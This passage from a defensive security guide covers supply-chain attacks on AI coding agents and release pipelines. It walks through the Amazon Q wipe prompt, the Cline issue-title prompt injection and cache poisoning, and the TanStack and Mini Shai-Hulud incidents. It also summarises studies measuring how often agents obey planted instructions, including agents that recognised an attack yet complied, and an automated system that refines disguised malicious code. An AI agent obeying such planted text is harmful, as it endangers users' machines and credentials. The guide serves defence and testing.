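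Gazzillo recommends limiting what each stage of a build can read and send, however the attacker got in. He cites recent work in which such limits stopped the XZ Utils attack, because a build stage does not normally need to read test files. The limits do not stop an attacker who uploads from their own computer with a stolen publishing credential.

### An outsider's commit in Amazon Q Developer

In July 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of its Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code with an outsider's malicious code in it. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident, CVE-2025-8217, to a GitHub token with excessive permissions in the configuration of CodeBuild, AWS's build service. The attacker used the token to commit the code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included it.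 AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

A second bulletin, from AWS (2025), explains how the token leaked. CodeBuild can build each pull request automatically, running the contributor's code on a machine that also holds a credential for the repository. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that code in a pull request could read this credential from the machine's memory. While investigating their report, AWS found that an attacker had already taken the credentials for two of its repositories this way. A token that could only read a public repository would have been almost useless to the attacker.

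The malicious code contained a prompt telling Amazon Q to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources, according to The Stack. AWS inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had kept it from running. The Stack, however, wrote that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines. It also quoted AWS commentator Corey Quinn, who doubted that AWS could know no customer had lost data. A syntax error affects every copy of a file equally, so AWS did not need to examine each machine, but the two accounts of what ran don't fully agree. In either case, the release process failed to protect users, and the attacker's mistake or restraint did.

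Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told The Stack that AWS had not explained, among other things, which repositories the token could change or how long the weakness had existed. He also said that the attacker had put the download step and the harmful prompt in separate commits, so the prompt never had to enter the main branch. If so, to catch the attack, a reviewer had to notice a small change to the build and check what it downloaded.

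AWS could have broken this chain by building outsiders' pull requests on machines without credentials, giving the build a read-only token, or requiring a person's approval for every commit, including those by automated accounts. AWS has since made CodeBuild's memory harder to read in some types of build, but it still strongly advises customers not to build untrusted contributors' pull requests automatically.

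One alternative AWS offered was a filter that starts builds only for trusted contributors. *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (AWS, January 2026) reported that such filters had failed in four of AWS's own repositories. The filters checked only whether a contributor's account number contained a trusted one, so a longer number could pass. Researchers from Wiz obtained an account with such a number and showed that they could commit code to one of the repositories. AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. Such filters should match the whole account number.

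### How a shared cache links two jobs

Each entry in a build cache has a name, often made from the operating system's name and a hash of the project's dependency list. A job computes the name it needs and, if the cache contains that entry, unpacks the stored files.

The hash in the cache entry's name is computed from the dependency list, not the stored files. If a job saves altered files under the expected name, the release job will unpack them as its own dependencies and run them during the build. This attack, called cache poisoning, requires only that the first job can write to the cache.

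On GitHub Actions, many low-privilege jobs could poison the build cache. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, Khan (2024) described how he first dismissed a job with a read-only token and no secrets as safe, then realised that it could do this. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub removes the least recently used entries when the cache is full, so an attacker could fill the cache to force out a legitimate entry, then save a malicious one under the same name.

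On 26 June 2026, GitHub limited which jobs can write to the main branch's Actions cache. A job that runs in the context of the main branch now gets read-only access to that cache if someone outside the project can trigger it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This appears to include jobs that start when a stranger opens an issue. Jobs started by a schedule or by a push to the repository can still write to the cache.

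This closes the easiest route for outsiders, but a malicious dependency in a job that runs after each merge could still poison the cache. Maintainers can restrict access further with GitHub's `cache-mode` setting, which applies to a single workflow or job. A simpler rule, from the documentation of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, is never to use caching in release builds. A release takes a few minutes longer without a cache, and few projects release often enough for that to matter.

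### Cline, from an issue to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. In December 2025 its developers set up an agent to sort new issues, and eight weeks later someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The dates below come from Cline's *Post-mortem* and from Adnan Khan, who found the flaw.

| Date | Event |
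|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds an issue-sorting agent that can run shell commands and that anyone with a GitHub account can start |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
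| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw after 39 days. Cline removes the workflows within 30 minutes and begins replacing its credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they hold working credentials for Cline, and Khan passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 |
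| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 a.m. | Cline releases version 2.4.0 and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

Version 2.3.0 was live for about eight hours. Its main program was identical to the previous release's, but the package had a new installation script that installed OpenClaw, the agent framework. It was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Download counts include automated downloads, so probably fewer developers were affected than that headline suggests.

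Cline states that the update delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. This fairly describes the damage, but an outsider still ran a command of their choice on every machine that installed the update, and could just as easily have chosen a harmful one.

Cline confirms that the issue-sorting workflow was vulnerable, that it shared a cache with the nightly release, and that the outsider published with an exposed token. It says only that an attacker could have used the issue to get the token.

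Khan demonstrated the first part of that route in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own API key and with debug logging turned on. In every attempt, text in an issue title led Claude to install a package whose script ran his code. He did not poison the cache or take a token in Cline's own pipeline. He based his account of those steps on Cline's workflow files and his experience with the same technique in other projects.

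It is still unknown how the token was taken. The failed nightly jobs showed typical traces of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published, so somebody had probably tampered with the cache. Khan considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but does not claim to have proved that it was used. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. The blog post that LWN quotes presents the issue title as the established cause, which this evidence does not support.

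| Step | Evidence | Control that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Text in an issue makes the agent run a command | Khan demonstrated it on a copy | An issue-sorting agent without a shell |
| The job alters the shared cache | Possible according to both Cline and Khan, with traces of tampering | Read-only cache access for the job, or no cache in the release job |
| The nightly job runs the altered files and exposes its tokens | Unconfirmed | Publishing from a separate job that runs no project code |
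| A nightly token can publish normal releases | Confirmed by how the registries assign tokens | A separate package and publisher account for nightly versions |
| The report gets no answer for 39 days | Confirmed | A named person who reads security reports |
| The exposed npm token survives | Confirmed | Trying the old token after revoking it |
| Version 2.3.0 goes live | Confirmed | A maintainer's approval before the registry releases a version |

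Cline told Khan that its normal releases required a maintainer's approval. But only the release workflow enforced this requirement, so an attacker with a stolen token could bypass it by publishing directly. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, while npm ties it to the package. Cline used the same publisher and package for nightly and normal releases, so the nightly job's credentials could also publish normal releases.

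Cline believed it had revoked the npm token because npm's page for the organisation showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. The company now tests whether a revoked credential still works. It has removed the issue-sorting agent, stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its stored npm tokens with short-lived identities.

### Publishing without a stored token

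Anyone who obtains a stored publishing token can use it from any computer until someone revokes it. Trusted publishing, which npm has offered to all its users since July 2025, removes the need to store a token. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, has an equivalent.

A maintainer first tells the registry which repository and workflow file may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that names the repository and the workflow. The registry accepts the upload if the signature is valid and the names match the maintainer's entry. The token follows the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard and expires soon afterwards.

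Setting up trusted publishing does not disable older tokens, which npm accepts until a maintainer chooses the setting that disallows them. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* infers from the registry's records that Cline had already set up trusted publishing and that the attacker bypassed it with a long-lived token. Cline's account mentions provenance only from version 2.4.0 onwards, so it is uncertain whether trusted publishing was set up earlier. Either way, trusted publishing gives little protection to a project that keeps an old token valid.

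On 11 May 2026, an attack on TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries, disproved the npm documentation's claim that the short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* records that the attacker used TanStack's legitimate publishing identity to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes.

SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for software builds, describes how the attack worked. A workflow ran code from an outsider's pull request with the main repository's privileges, and that code poisoned the cache. The release workflow later restored the poisoned files, which read the identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish malicious versions of the packages. The workflow's tests then failed, but the malicious versions were already on npm. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from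 the AI company Mistral.

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) changed its standard checkout action to block common ways for a privileged workflow to fetch unreviewed code from a fork, which is the first step of the attack. A malicious dependency could still start the same attack from inside a release job.

Since a short lifetime does not stop code that is already running, maintainers should allow only one small job to request the identity, and that job should run no project code. The example workflow in npm's documentation instead installs dependencies, builds, tests and publishes in a single job that has permission to request an identity throughout. A malicious dependency could use that permission before the publishing step begins.

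With staged publishing, a workflow uploads a new version to a queue, and users cannot install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. The workflow's identity can add a version to the queue but cannot approve one. Staged publishing has been generally available on npm since May 2026, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). The registry also scans each version for malware, and the approval button stays disabled until the scan ends, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

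With this restriction in place, the TanStack attacker could only have added releases to the queue. Since 3 September 2026, new trusted publishing configurations have allowed only staging by default. Configurations from before 20 May still publish directly, so maintainers of older projects have to add the restriction themselves.

The control depends on how carefully the maintainer reviews each package. According to npm, a maintainer can approve up to 100 packages with a single authentication, which suits a large project but makes it easy to approve versions without reading them. It is better to download the staged package and compare it with the previous release. In Cline's case, the comparison would have shown two changed entries in one file, the version number and the new installation script.

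### What signatures and attestations can show

Sigstore, the signing service behind npm's attestations, lets projects sign releases without storing and protecting a private key for years, as they previously had to. Its certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the workflow's identity token and issues a certificate for a temporary key. The workflow signs with that key and then discards it.

The signature covers a provenance attestation, which contains the package's hash and identifies the repository, source version, workflow and build platform. npm creates the attestation automatically only when a project uses trusted publishing from GitHub Actions or GitLab to release a public package from a public repository. npm also supports CircleCI, but does not automatically create attestations for builds there.

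| Evidence | What it covers | Who checks it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package hash | The exact contents of the package | The package manager | During installation |
| Workflow identity | The repository and workflow that ask to publish | The registry and Sigstore | During publishing |
| Provenance attestation | The package's hash, source and build process | The user's organisation, or a tool acting for it | Before installation, if anyone checks at all |
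| Source attestation | How the source change was reviewed and accepted | The release process or the user's organisation | Before the build or installation |

A provenance attestation protects users only if someone checks it. A useful check specifies the exact repository and workflow, because a valid signature alone shows only that someone's pipeline built the package. Such a check would have rejected Cline 2.3.0, because the attacker uploaded it with a token and could not produce an attestation from Cline's workflow. But if Cline's earlier releases also had no attestations, the check would have rejected those too.

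The SLSA levels describe how far a user can trust the attestation itself. SLSA's *Build* defines them as follows.

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | None |
| Build L1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Catches mistakes, but an attacker can easily forge it |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
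| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Prevents most tampering during the build |

Several reports described the malicious TanStack packages as having valid L3 attestations. SLSA disputes this and puts npm's built-in provenance at L2. The signatures were genuine and the attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow, but the platform had allowed one job to poison another's cache and the build to reach the signing identity, both of which L3 forbids. SLSA is defending its own framework, and its claim that an L3 platform would have stopped the attack follows almost directly from the definition of L3. For a project choosing a build service, it is important to verify which level the service actually provides. On GitHub, reaching L3 means building through a shared workflow that individual developers do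 not write, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

Even L3 can't show that the source is harmless. If AWS had built Amazon Q 1.84.0 on a perfect L3 platform, the attestation would have correctly identified the official repository and the commit containing the attacker's code, and every build check would have passed. Investigators could have used the attestation to find the commit afterwards, but users would have had no warning from it.

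Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification adds a Source Track, with levels for how a project controls changes to its source. A source attestation can record whether the repository's protection rules were active, who was involved and whether the required reviews took place, but not whether the reviewers understood what they approved. A release process that required this attestation could have blocked the Amazon Q commit if nobody had reviewed it.

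### Choosing among the remaining controls

Two-person review, separate runners, uncached builds, reproducible builds and delayed rollout protect different parts of the release. The table shows how each applies to the three incidents.

| Control | Amazon Q | Cline | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person review of source changes | Could have stopped it, if the rule also applied to automated accounts | No effect, as the attacker did not change the source | No effect, as the attacker did not change the main branch |
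| Separate release runners | Would have protected the token if pull requests ran on machines without it | Not enough, because the jobs shared a cache | Not enough, for the same reason |
| No shared cache | No effect | Would have closed the suspected route to the token | Would have stopped it |
| Reproducible builds | No effect, as the source itself was malicious | Would have revealed the added script | Would have revealed the altered packages |
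| Delayed rollout | Would have protected users who waited a few days | Would have protected users who waited a day | Would have protected users who waited an hour |

Two-person review is the only one of these controls that examines what the source is meant to do. The hosting site has to enforce it, since otherwise anyone with a token that can write directly to the release branch could bypass it. The reviewer should read build scripts and workflow files as carefully as the program, and inspect anything those files download. Requiring a second person slows down urgent fixes, and many small projects have only one active maintainer.

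Cline's issue-sorting job already ran in a temporary environment that could not change the source, but the shared cache undid much of that isolation. A project that separates its runners therefore has to check everything that still passes between them, including caches, saved files and credentials.

A build is reproducible if the same source always produces the same bytes. Someone else can then build the package on their own machines and compare the result, which exposes tampering even when the attacker controlled the original pipeline. Many builds include the time or a folder name in their output, so making one reproducible can take a lot of work. The comparison also cannot detect a malicious dependency that both builds use, and it protects users only if it happens before they install the package. An easier check is to compare the published files with the source, as Cline did for every npm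 release published while its token was exposed.

With delayed rollout, users wait until a new version has been public for a set time before installing it. A three-day delay would have worked well in all three cases. The TanStack attack was publicly known within 20 minutes, according to traeai's *Postmortem*, a repost of TanStack's own account. Cline's unauthorised version lasted about eight hours, and Quinn estimates that the altered Amazon Q was the default version for roughly two days.

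The delay helps only if someone else finds the problem first, and an attacker who knows about the delay can write code that stays inactive for a week. The delay also postpones security fixes, so urgent ones need an early review, as with extension updates. Developers can also delay a release for most users by offering it to a small group first.

For most small projects, it makes sense to start by removing the cache from release jobs, disallowing stored tokens and turning on staged publishing, because these changes take an afternoon and need little upkeep. Enforced review should come next if the project has a second maintainer. Reproducible builds are most worthwhile for an agent with many users, because one bad release would do enough harm to justify the work.

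### Rebuilding the example project's nightly release

The example project's release job still builds, tests and publishes on one runner, with a stored npm token in its environment. Any dependency that turns malicious could steal the token. The maintainers divide the work into three jobs on separate runners.

| Job | Runs project code | Credentials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Yes, with pinned dependencies and no cache | None | One package file and its hash |
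| Test | Yes, on a copy of the package | None | Pass or fail |
| Publish | No | A short-lived identity that can only stage a version | A version waiting for approval |

The publishing job starts only after the tests pass. It checks the package against the hash from the build job, so the tests cannot replace the file. It also uploads the package without installing it or running any of its scripts.

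If maintainers had to approve every nightly release, they would soon stop reading what they approved. They therefore publish nightly versions without approval under a separate package name, for volunteers who accept the risk. The nightly workflow's identity has no permissions on the main package. The main package gets a new version every two weeks, and a maintainer compares it with the previous release before approving it.

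A dependency that turns malicious despite the earlier review can alter the package during the build, and the altered package may still pass the tests. But there is no token for the dependency to steal, and it cannot publish anything itself. The nightly volunteers might still receive the altered package. Users of the main package are safe if the maintainer notices the unexpected change, which is easier when the comparison covers the finished package as well as the source.

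Finally, the maintainers disallow tokens in npm's settings, revoke the old token, and try using it to confirm that npm rejects it.

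## Testing whether the defences hold

A maintainer still has to test these controls on a real runner after setting them up. An enabled filter may still miss most attacks, and one wrong path in a sandbox policy can leave a credential readable.

### What counts as a successful attack

A test should establish whether a forbidden effect occurred, such as a protected file changing, a prohibited program starting, or a secret leaving the machine. The tester checks this from outside the agent by comparing the disk before and after the run, recording which processes start, and running a server that logs whatever the agent sends to it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises never letting the system under test grade itself.

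Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, show how much an attack's measured success rate depends on the evidence used. They put the attack text in a rule file, an instruction file of the sort that developers download and share. The text told the agent to replace a well-known Python package with an imitation that the attacker controlled. In the main experiment, agents wrote the imitation into their code in 79.3% of tasks on average, but the imitation ran in only 67.7%.

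The researchers also read the full record of 87 tasks by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. In three tasks, the agent recognised the attack but complied anyway, so a tester who looked only for signs of suspicion would have counted these as successful defences. In another 33, the agent tried to load the imitation package, found that it was not installed and went back to the genuine one. These would have been counted as successful attacks if the tester had looked only at the first version of the code.

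### AIShellJack, a baseline from 2025

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a system called AIShellJack to test two code editors with agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They wrote 314 attack texts covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers use. The techniques ranged from listing environment variables to creating user accounts. The researchers put each text into a rule file, opened a real open-source project in the editor and asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules. They set both editors to run commands without asking for approval.

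| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically by Cursor | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

These results come from one TypeScript project. Across five projects, Cursor's automatic setting had success rates from 66.9% to 84.1%.

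AIShellJack counted an attack as successful if the log of executed commands showed at least a partial match with the expected command. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the software had classified 99.1% correctly. Of the successful attacks, 89.6% had carried out the whole intended action. The success rates therefore measure how often the agent followed the attacker's instructions at least in part, and it completed the whole action somewhat less often.

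The researchers ran each test once and do not describe any comparison runs with clean rule files. Clean runs would have been most useful for attacks that only gather information about the computer, because an agent reorganising a project lists and searches files even without an attack.

The figures describe products and models from mid-2025. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) repeats the AIShellJack range of 41% to 84% and adds no measurements of newer models.

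### What later tests found

Newer models still follow planted instructions. *Skill-Inject* (2026) hid instructions in skills. Three OpenAI models from the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Codex series followed them in more than 65% of cases, and Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, did so in 41% to 52%.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues is the closest successor to AIShellJack because it also used rule files. They automatically improved their attack text against OpenHands running an open model, then tested the finished text on other combinations of agent and model. Depending on which package it replaced, the imitation package ran in 79% to 93% of tasks in Cursor with Composer 2.5, 39% to 98% in OpenHands with GPT-5.5, and 31% to 58% in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Most of these tasks asked for a single new file. When agents had to change several files in an existing project, the imitation ran in only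 7 of 43 tasks, perhaps because the attack text made up a smaller part of what the model read.

Cruder attacks succeed less often. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added barely disguised data-stealing code to 20 real repositories and counted an attack as successful only when their own server received the target file. The attack succeeded in 22.6% of Codex runs with GPT-5.4 and 23.0% with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.4, it succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked Codex to run the project's tests, but in 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug.

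Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of only 6.6%, but the paper's inventory records no completed tasks in those 610 runs. Either the agent was not working properly or the scoring was wrong. A scoring error is plausible because the paper gives completion rates of both 64.3% and 36.8% for the same set of Codex runs. Until someone resolves this, the 6.6% is weak evidence that Claude Code resists the attack.

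The attacks and the definitions of success differ too much between these studies to show whether agents have become safer since 2025.

### Repositories poisoned automatically

In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) automated most of the attacker's work. Their system, TrojanForge, takes a harmless repository, a development task and an intended harm, and produces a poisoned copy of the repository in which the harm should occur while an agent does the task. They started with 136 open-source projects that had test suites and real issues, and used a language model to write a realistic task for each.

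TrojanForge first runs the target agent on the task in the clean project to find which parts of the code run, because malicious code anywhere else would never start. It then tells a reviewing agent, which uses the same model as the target, that the project contains something malicious, and asks it to rank those parts by how suspicious they look. TrojanForge chooses where to put the malicious code from the parts ranked least suspicious.

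Next, it writes four disguised versions and runs the target agent on each. If all four fail, it studies the agent's recorded reasoning to find out what gave them away and writes four more, for up to three rounds. It saves every disguise that works and reuses the idea on later repositories.

The researchers verified four harms by comparing recorded values, without asking a model to judge. The table shows the share of repositories in which TrojanForge eventually succeeded.

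| Harm | Evidence required | DeepSeek's harness | Codex | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Model used) | | V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-Luna | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
| Data theft | Fake secrets arrive in the researchers' mailbox during the run | 76% | 45% | 41% | 61% |
| Destruction | A listed file is missing, or a decoy's hash has changed | 44% | 85% | 44% | 45% |
| Tampering | The attacker's values appear in settings that did not contain them before | 85% | 65% | 74% | 94% |
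| Backdoor | A hidden account or login bypass appears that was absent before | 94% | 97% | 100% | 91% |
| All four | | 75.0% | 73.1% | 64.7% | 73.8% |

The researchers also ran the tasks on 80 clean repositories to confirm that ordinary work did not trigger the checks.

These percentages are per repository, and TrojanForge could try up to twelve disguises on each. Its 384 successes took 3,855 trials, about ten each. It was also given the user's task and could test disguises on the same agent. A real attacker can rent the same agent but usually has to guess the task, although "run the tests" would often be a good guess.

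The researchers then replayed the 384 poisoned repositories on other combinations of harness and model, covering 12 models in total. In a matched comparison, attacks made for other agents worked on Opus 4.8 28% to 29% of the time, whichever harness it ran in. Attacks tailored to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had worked 64.7% of the time. A company that tested Claude Code only with a fixed set of other people's attacks could therefore underestimate its exposure by half.

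Yang and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the harness. In the replays, changing the model moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, compared with at most 9 for changing the harness. But they gave all four harnesses the same tool protocol and tested no added defences, so the experiment is weak evidence about well-configured harnesses. For example, the stolen secrets left by email, which a sandbox without a network connection would have prevented whichever model was inside.

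### What added defences changed

Other studies did compare agents with and without a defence. Zhu and colleagues added security rules to Codex's guidance, such as a ban on running unverified code. The share of runs in which the agent warned the user rose from 10.5% to 14.8%, but the attack's success rate barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.3%. The researchers suggest that many warnings came too late to stop the code. A harness that paused the agent at the first warning might stop more attacks, but only if the warning came before the command. The warnings tested in *Skill-Inject* lowered the success rate for Sonnet 4.5 but had little effect on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

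Wang and colleagues gave five detectors 100 ordinary rule files and 100 copies containing their attack text.

| Detector | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

If 10 of every 1,000 shared rule files were malicious, PIShield, which has the best balance in the table, would catch about eight of them and raise about 109 false alarms.

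Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tried to get around restrictions on terminal commands by telling Cursor to write the harmful command into a program file and run the file. In 277 of 314 tests, the file contained code that matched the attack's aim. The researchers inspected the files but did not measure how many had the intended effect.

All of these defences either rely on a model's judgement or restrict only the form of a command. None of the studies tested agents without network access or without permission to merge, so maintainers who depend on such limits have to test them on their own systems.

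### How to read a success rate

An attack that rarely succeeds is still a threat if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The example project's labelling agent handles up to 100 issues a day, so an attacker could make that many attempts in one day.

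*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a public competition, reports that three common attack strategies each succeeded in 3.4% of more than 50,000 attempts. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have a 50% chance of at least one success, and 100 would have a 97% chance.

An average success rate of 3.4% could also mean that the attack always works on a few targets and never works on the rest. Repeating it on the same target would then give the same result. Isbarov and colleagues' live attacks on GitHub workflows were closer to this pattern, since all five runs of each combination had the same outcome.

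The same formula shows that a clean test record proves little. A system that fails 5% of the time would pass 60 independent trials in a row about 4.6% of the time. Sixty trials without a successful attack therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 300 trials would lower it to about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

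These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, and an adaptive attacker looks for different ones. One AIShellJack experiment presented 20 harmful commands as a debugging aid, and none succeeded. That result alone would give an upper limit of 14% on the success rate, but 17 of the 20 succeeded when the experiment presented them as compulsory.

An adaptive attacker also learns from failure, so the probability of success rises with each attempt. Yang and colleagues compared TrojanForge with a simple attack that made one attempt at a random place in the code. On DeepSeek's harness, the simple attack stole data in 1 of 34 repositories. Twelve independent attempts at that rate would succeed in about 30% of repositories. TrojanForge succeeded in 76% with at most twelve attempts, using feedback and carefully chosen places in the code.

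### A test plan for the example project

Simulators missed most of Isbarov and colleagues' working attacks, so the example project's maintainers test on the real hosting site. They use a disposable copy of the repository with the same workflows and runners but no real credentials. They attack it from an outsider's account and plant one harmless marker for each forbidden effect.

| Forbidden effect | Harmless marker | Where the maintainers look |
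|---|---|---|
| An issue makes the labelling job run a command | A command that creates an empty file with a unique name | The runner's disk and its record of started processes |
| An issue changes a different issue | A second issue without labels | The hosting site's record of that issue |
| Settings in a pull request start a program | A hook that creates another empty file | The disk of the review runner |
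| A contributor's test reaches the network | A request to a server that the maintainers run | The server's log |
| A secret leaves a job | A fake key, stored where the real one would be | The server's log, the job's log and posted comments |
| The review agent merges a change | A pull request that adds an empty file | The latest commit on the main branch |
| An outsider's file gets into a release | A named file that the labelling job tries to save in a cache | The contents of the built package |
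| A job publishes without approval | A new version of a throwaway package | The registry's list of public versions |

Before trusting a clean result, testers switch off the relevant defence in the copy and confirm that the marker appears. Otherwise, an attack that failed because of a typo could be mistaken for one that the sandbox blocked. They also run each workflow on harmless input to confirm that no marker appears. The markers have ordinary-looking names because one malicious tool in Kan and colleagues' experiments acted harmlessly whenever it detected a test environment.

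The maintainers test limits that ordinary software enforces by replacing the model with a short script that requests every forbidden action. The harness should refuse all of them, and the sandbox should block any command that gets through. This test shows what a completely hijacked model could do, and it needs few repetitions because the software should respond the same way each time.

Testing how the real model reacts to hostile text takes more runs. The maintainers write 60 different attack texts for the labelling agent and run each five times, resetting the runner after every run. Following Dehghantanha's advice to prefer worst-case reporting, they count a text as successful if any of its five runs succeeds. If no text succeeds, they claim an upper limit of about 5% on the success rate. They calculate this from the 60 texts rather than the 300 runs, because runs of the same text may not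 be independent. At $0.11 for the longest possible issue, all 300 runs cost at most $33.

A dishonest review leaves no marker, so the maintainers test for it by putting a known flaw into each of 20 pull requests and comparing how often the review agent reports the flaw with and without hostile text in the pull request description.

They also run legitimate tasks with the defences on and off, using 50 old issues with known labels and 20 old pull requests with known bugs. They record correct labels, bugs found, running time and requests for approval. Without this comparison, an agent that does less work can look safer. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, very short requests lowered the attack rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. In one case they examined closely, the agent ran two test commands instead of six.

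The maintainers repeat the tests whenever the model, the harness or the configuration (including the runner's disk image and any extension) changes. A newer or larger model may be more or less resistant to attack. In Yang and colleagues' replays, the average attack rate fell from 55.7% with GLM-5.2 to 28.4% with GLM-5.3, but it was higher with DeepSeek's V4-Pro (61.4%) than with V4-Flash (53.6%).

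Dehghantanha suggests running such tests automatically and blocking any change that raises the rate of unsafe actions by more than two percentage points. That threshold is too fine for the survey's example of 100 trials per type of attack, because chance alone will often move the result by three points if the true rate is 10%. The maintainers use a stricter and simpler rule for the effects in the table. A single marker blocks the change until someone has found the cause.

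The scripted tests take minutes, so they run on every change. The tests with the real model run whenever the model or the guidance it reads changes. They also run once a month, because a provider may alter a hosted model without renaming it. Each month, one maintainer also spends an afternoon reading the agent's logs and trying to make failed attacks succeed, then adds any that work to the collection.

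## Detecting tampering and restoring a compromised agent

Tests cover only the attacks that somebody has thought of. When an attack they don't cover succeeds, the maintainers have to notice it, work out what the attacker could reach and return the system to a state they can trust. A worm that spread in May 2026 showed that recovery takes more than deleting the malicious package.

### Malware that outlasted its package

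On 19 May 2026, an attacker who had taken over one npm maintainer's account published altered versions of 323 packages, many of them from AntV, a popular family of charting libraries. During installation, an altered package ran a script that stole credentials and used any suitable npm token it found to publish altered versions of more packages. The attack was part of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, which had hit TanStack eight days earlier. The name recalls Shai-Hulud, an older worm that had compromised more than 500 packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

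Snyk's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits AntV* (2026) counts 637 malicious versions and Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits @antv Ecosystem, 639 Compromised npm Package Versions* (2026) counts 639, both across 323 packages. Snyk dates the uploads from 01:39 to 02:06 UTC and Socket from about 01:56 to 02:56, so a team checking its installations needs to search from 01:39 to 02:56. Socket detected the versions a median of 6.7 minutes after publication, but this did not help anyone who had already installed one, because the malware also left files elsewhere on the computer.

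| What the malware left | Where | When it ran again |
|---|---|---|
| A hook for Claude Code | The project's agent settings | At the start of every session |
| A task for Visual Studio Code | The project's editor settings | Whenever someone opened the folder |
| A background service | The user's home folder | Continuously, checking GitHub every hour for new commands from the attacker |
| A token monitor | The user's home folder | Every 60 seconds, checking the stolen GitHub tokens |

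Uninstalling a package doesn't remove these files, because they are outside the package's folder. Clearing the agent's conversation removes only text that the model would have read, so the harness still starts the hook from the settings file. According to Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, the hook runs before the user types anything, without a prompt or visible output.

Cleaning one project was not enough either. According to Sonar, the malware searched the computer for other projects with Claude Code or Visual Studio Code settings and added its hooks there. Armor's *Your AI coding agents aren't on anyone's inventory* reports that the malware wrote to every repository it could access. If a developer commits the modified files, the hooks can run on the computers of colleagues who never installed the package.

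The published analyses disagree about whether the AntV version ran on developers' computers. Snyk describes it doing so, but Microsoft's *Mini Shai-Hulud compromised @antv npm packages enable CI/CD credential theft* (2026) states that it exited immediately unless it was on a Linux runner for GitHub Actions. Microsoft may have mistaken a check on one function for a check on the whole program. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, shows that a similar check in the TanStack version controlled only the part that read secrets from the runner's memory. Until someone settles this, developers who installed an affected package should assume that their computers are compromised.

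### What to record in advance

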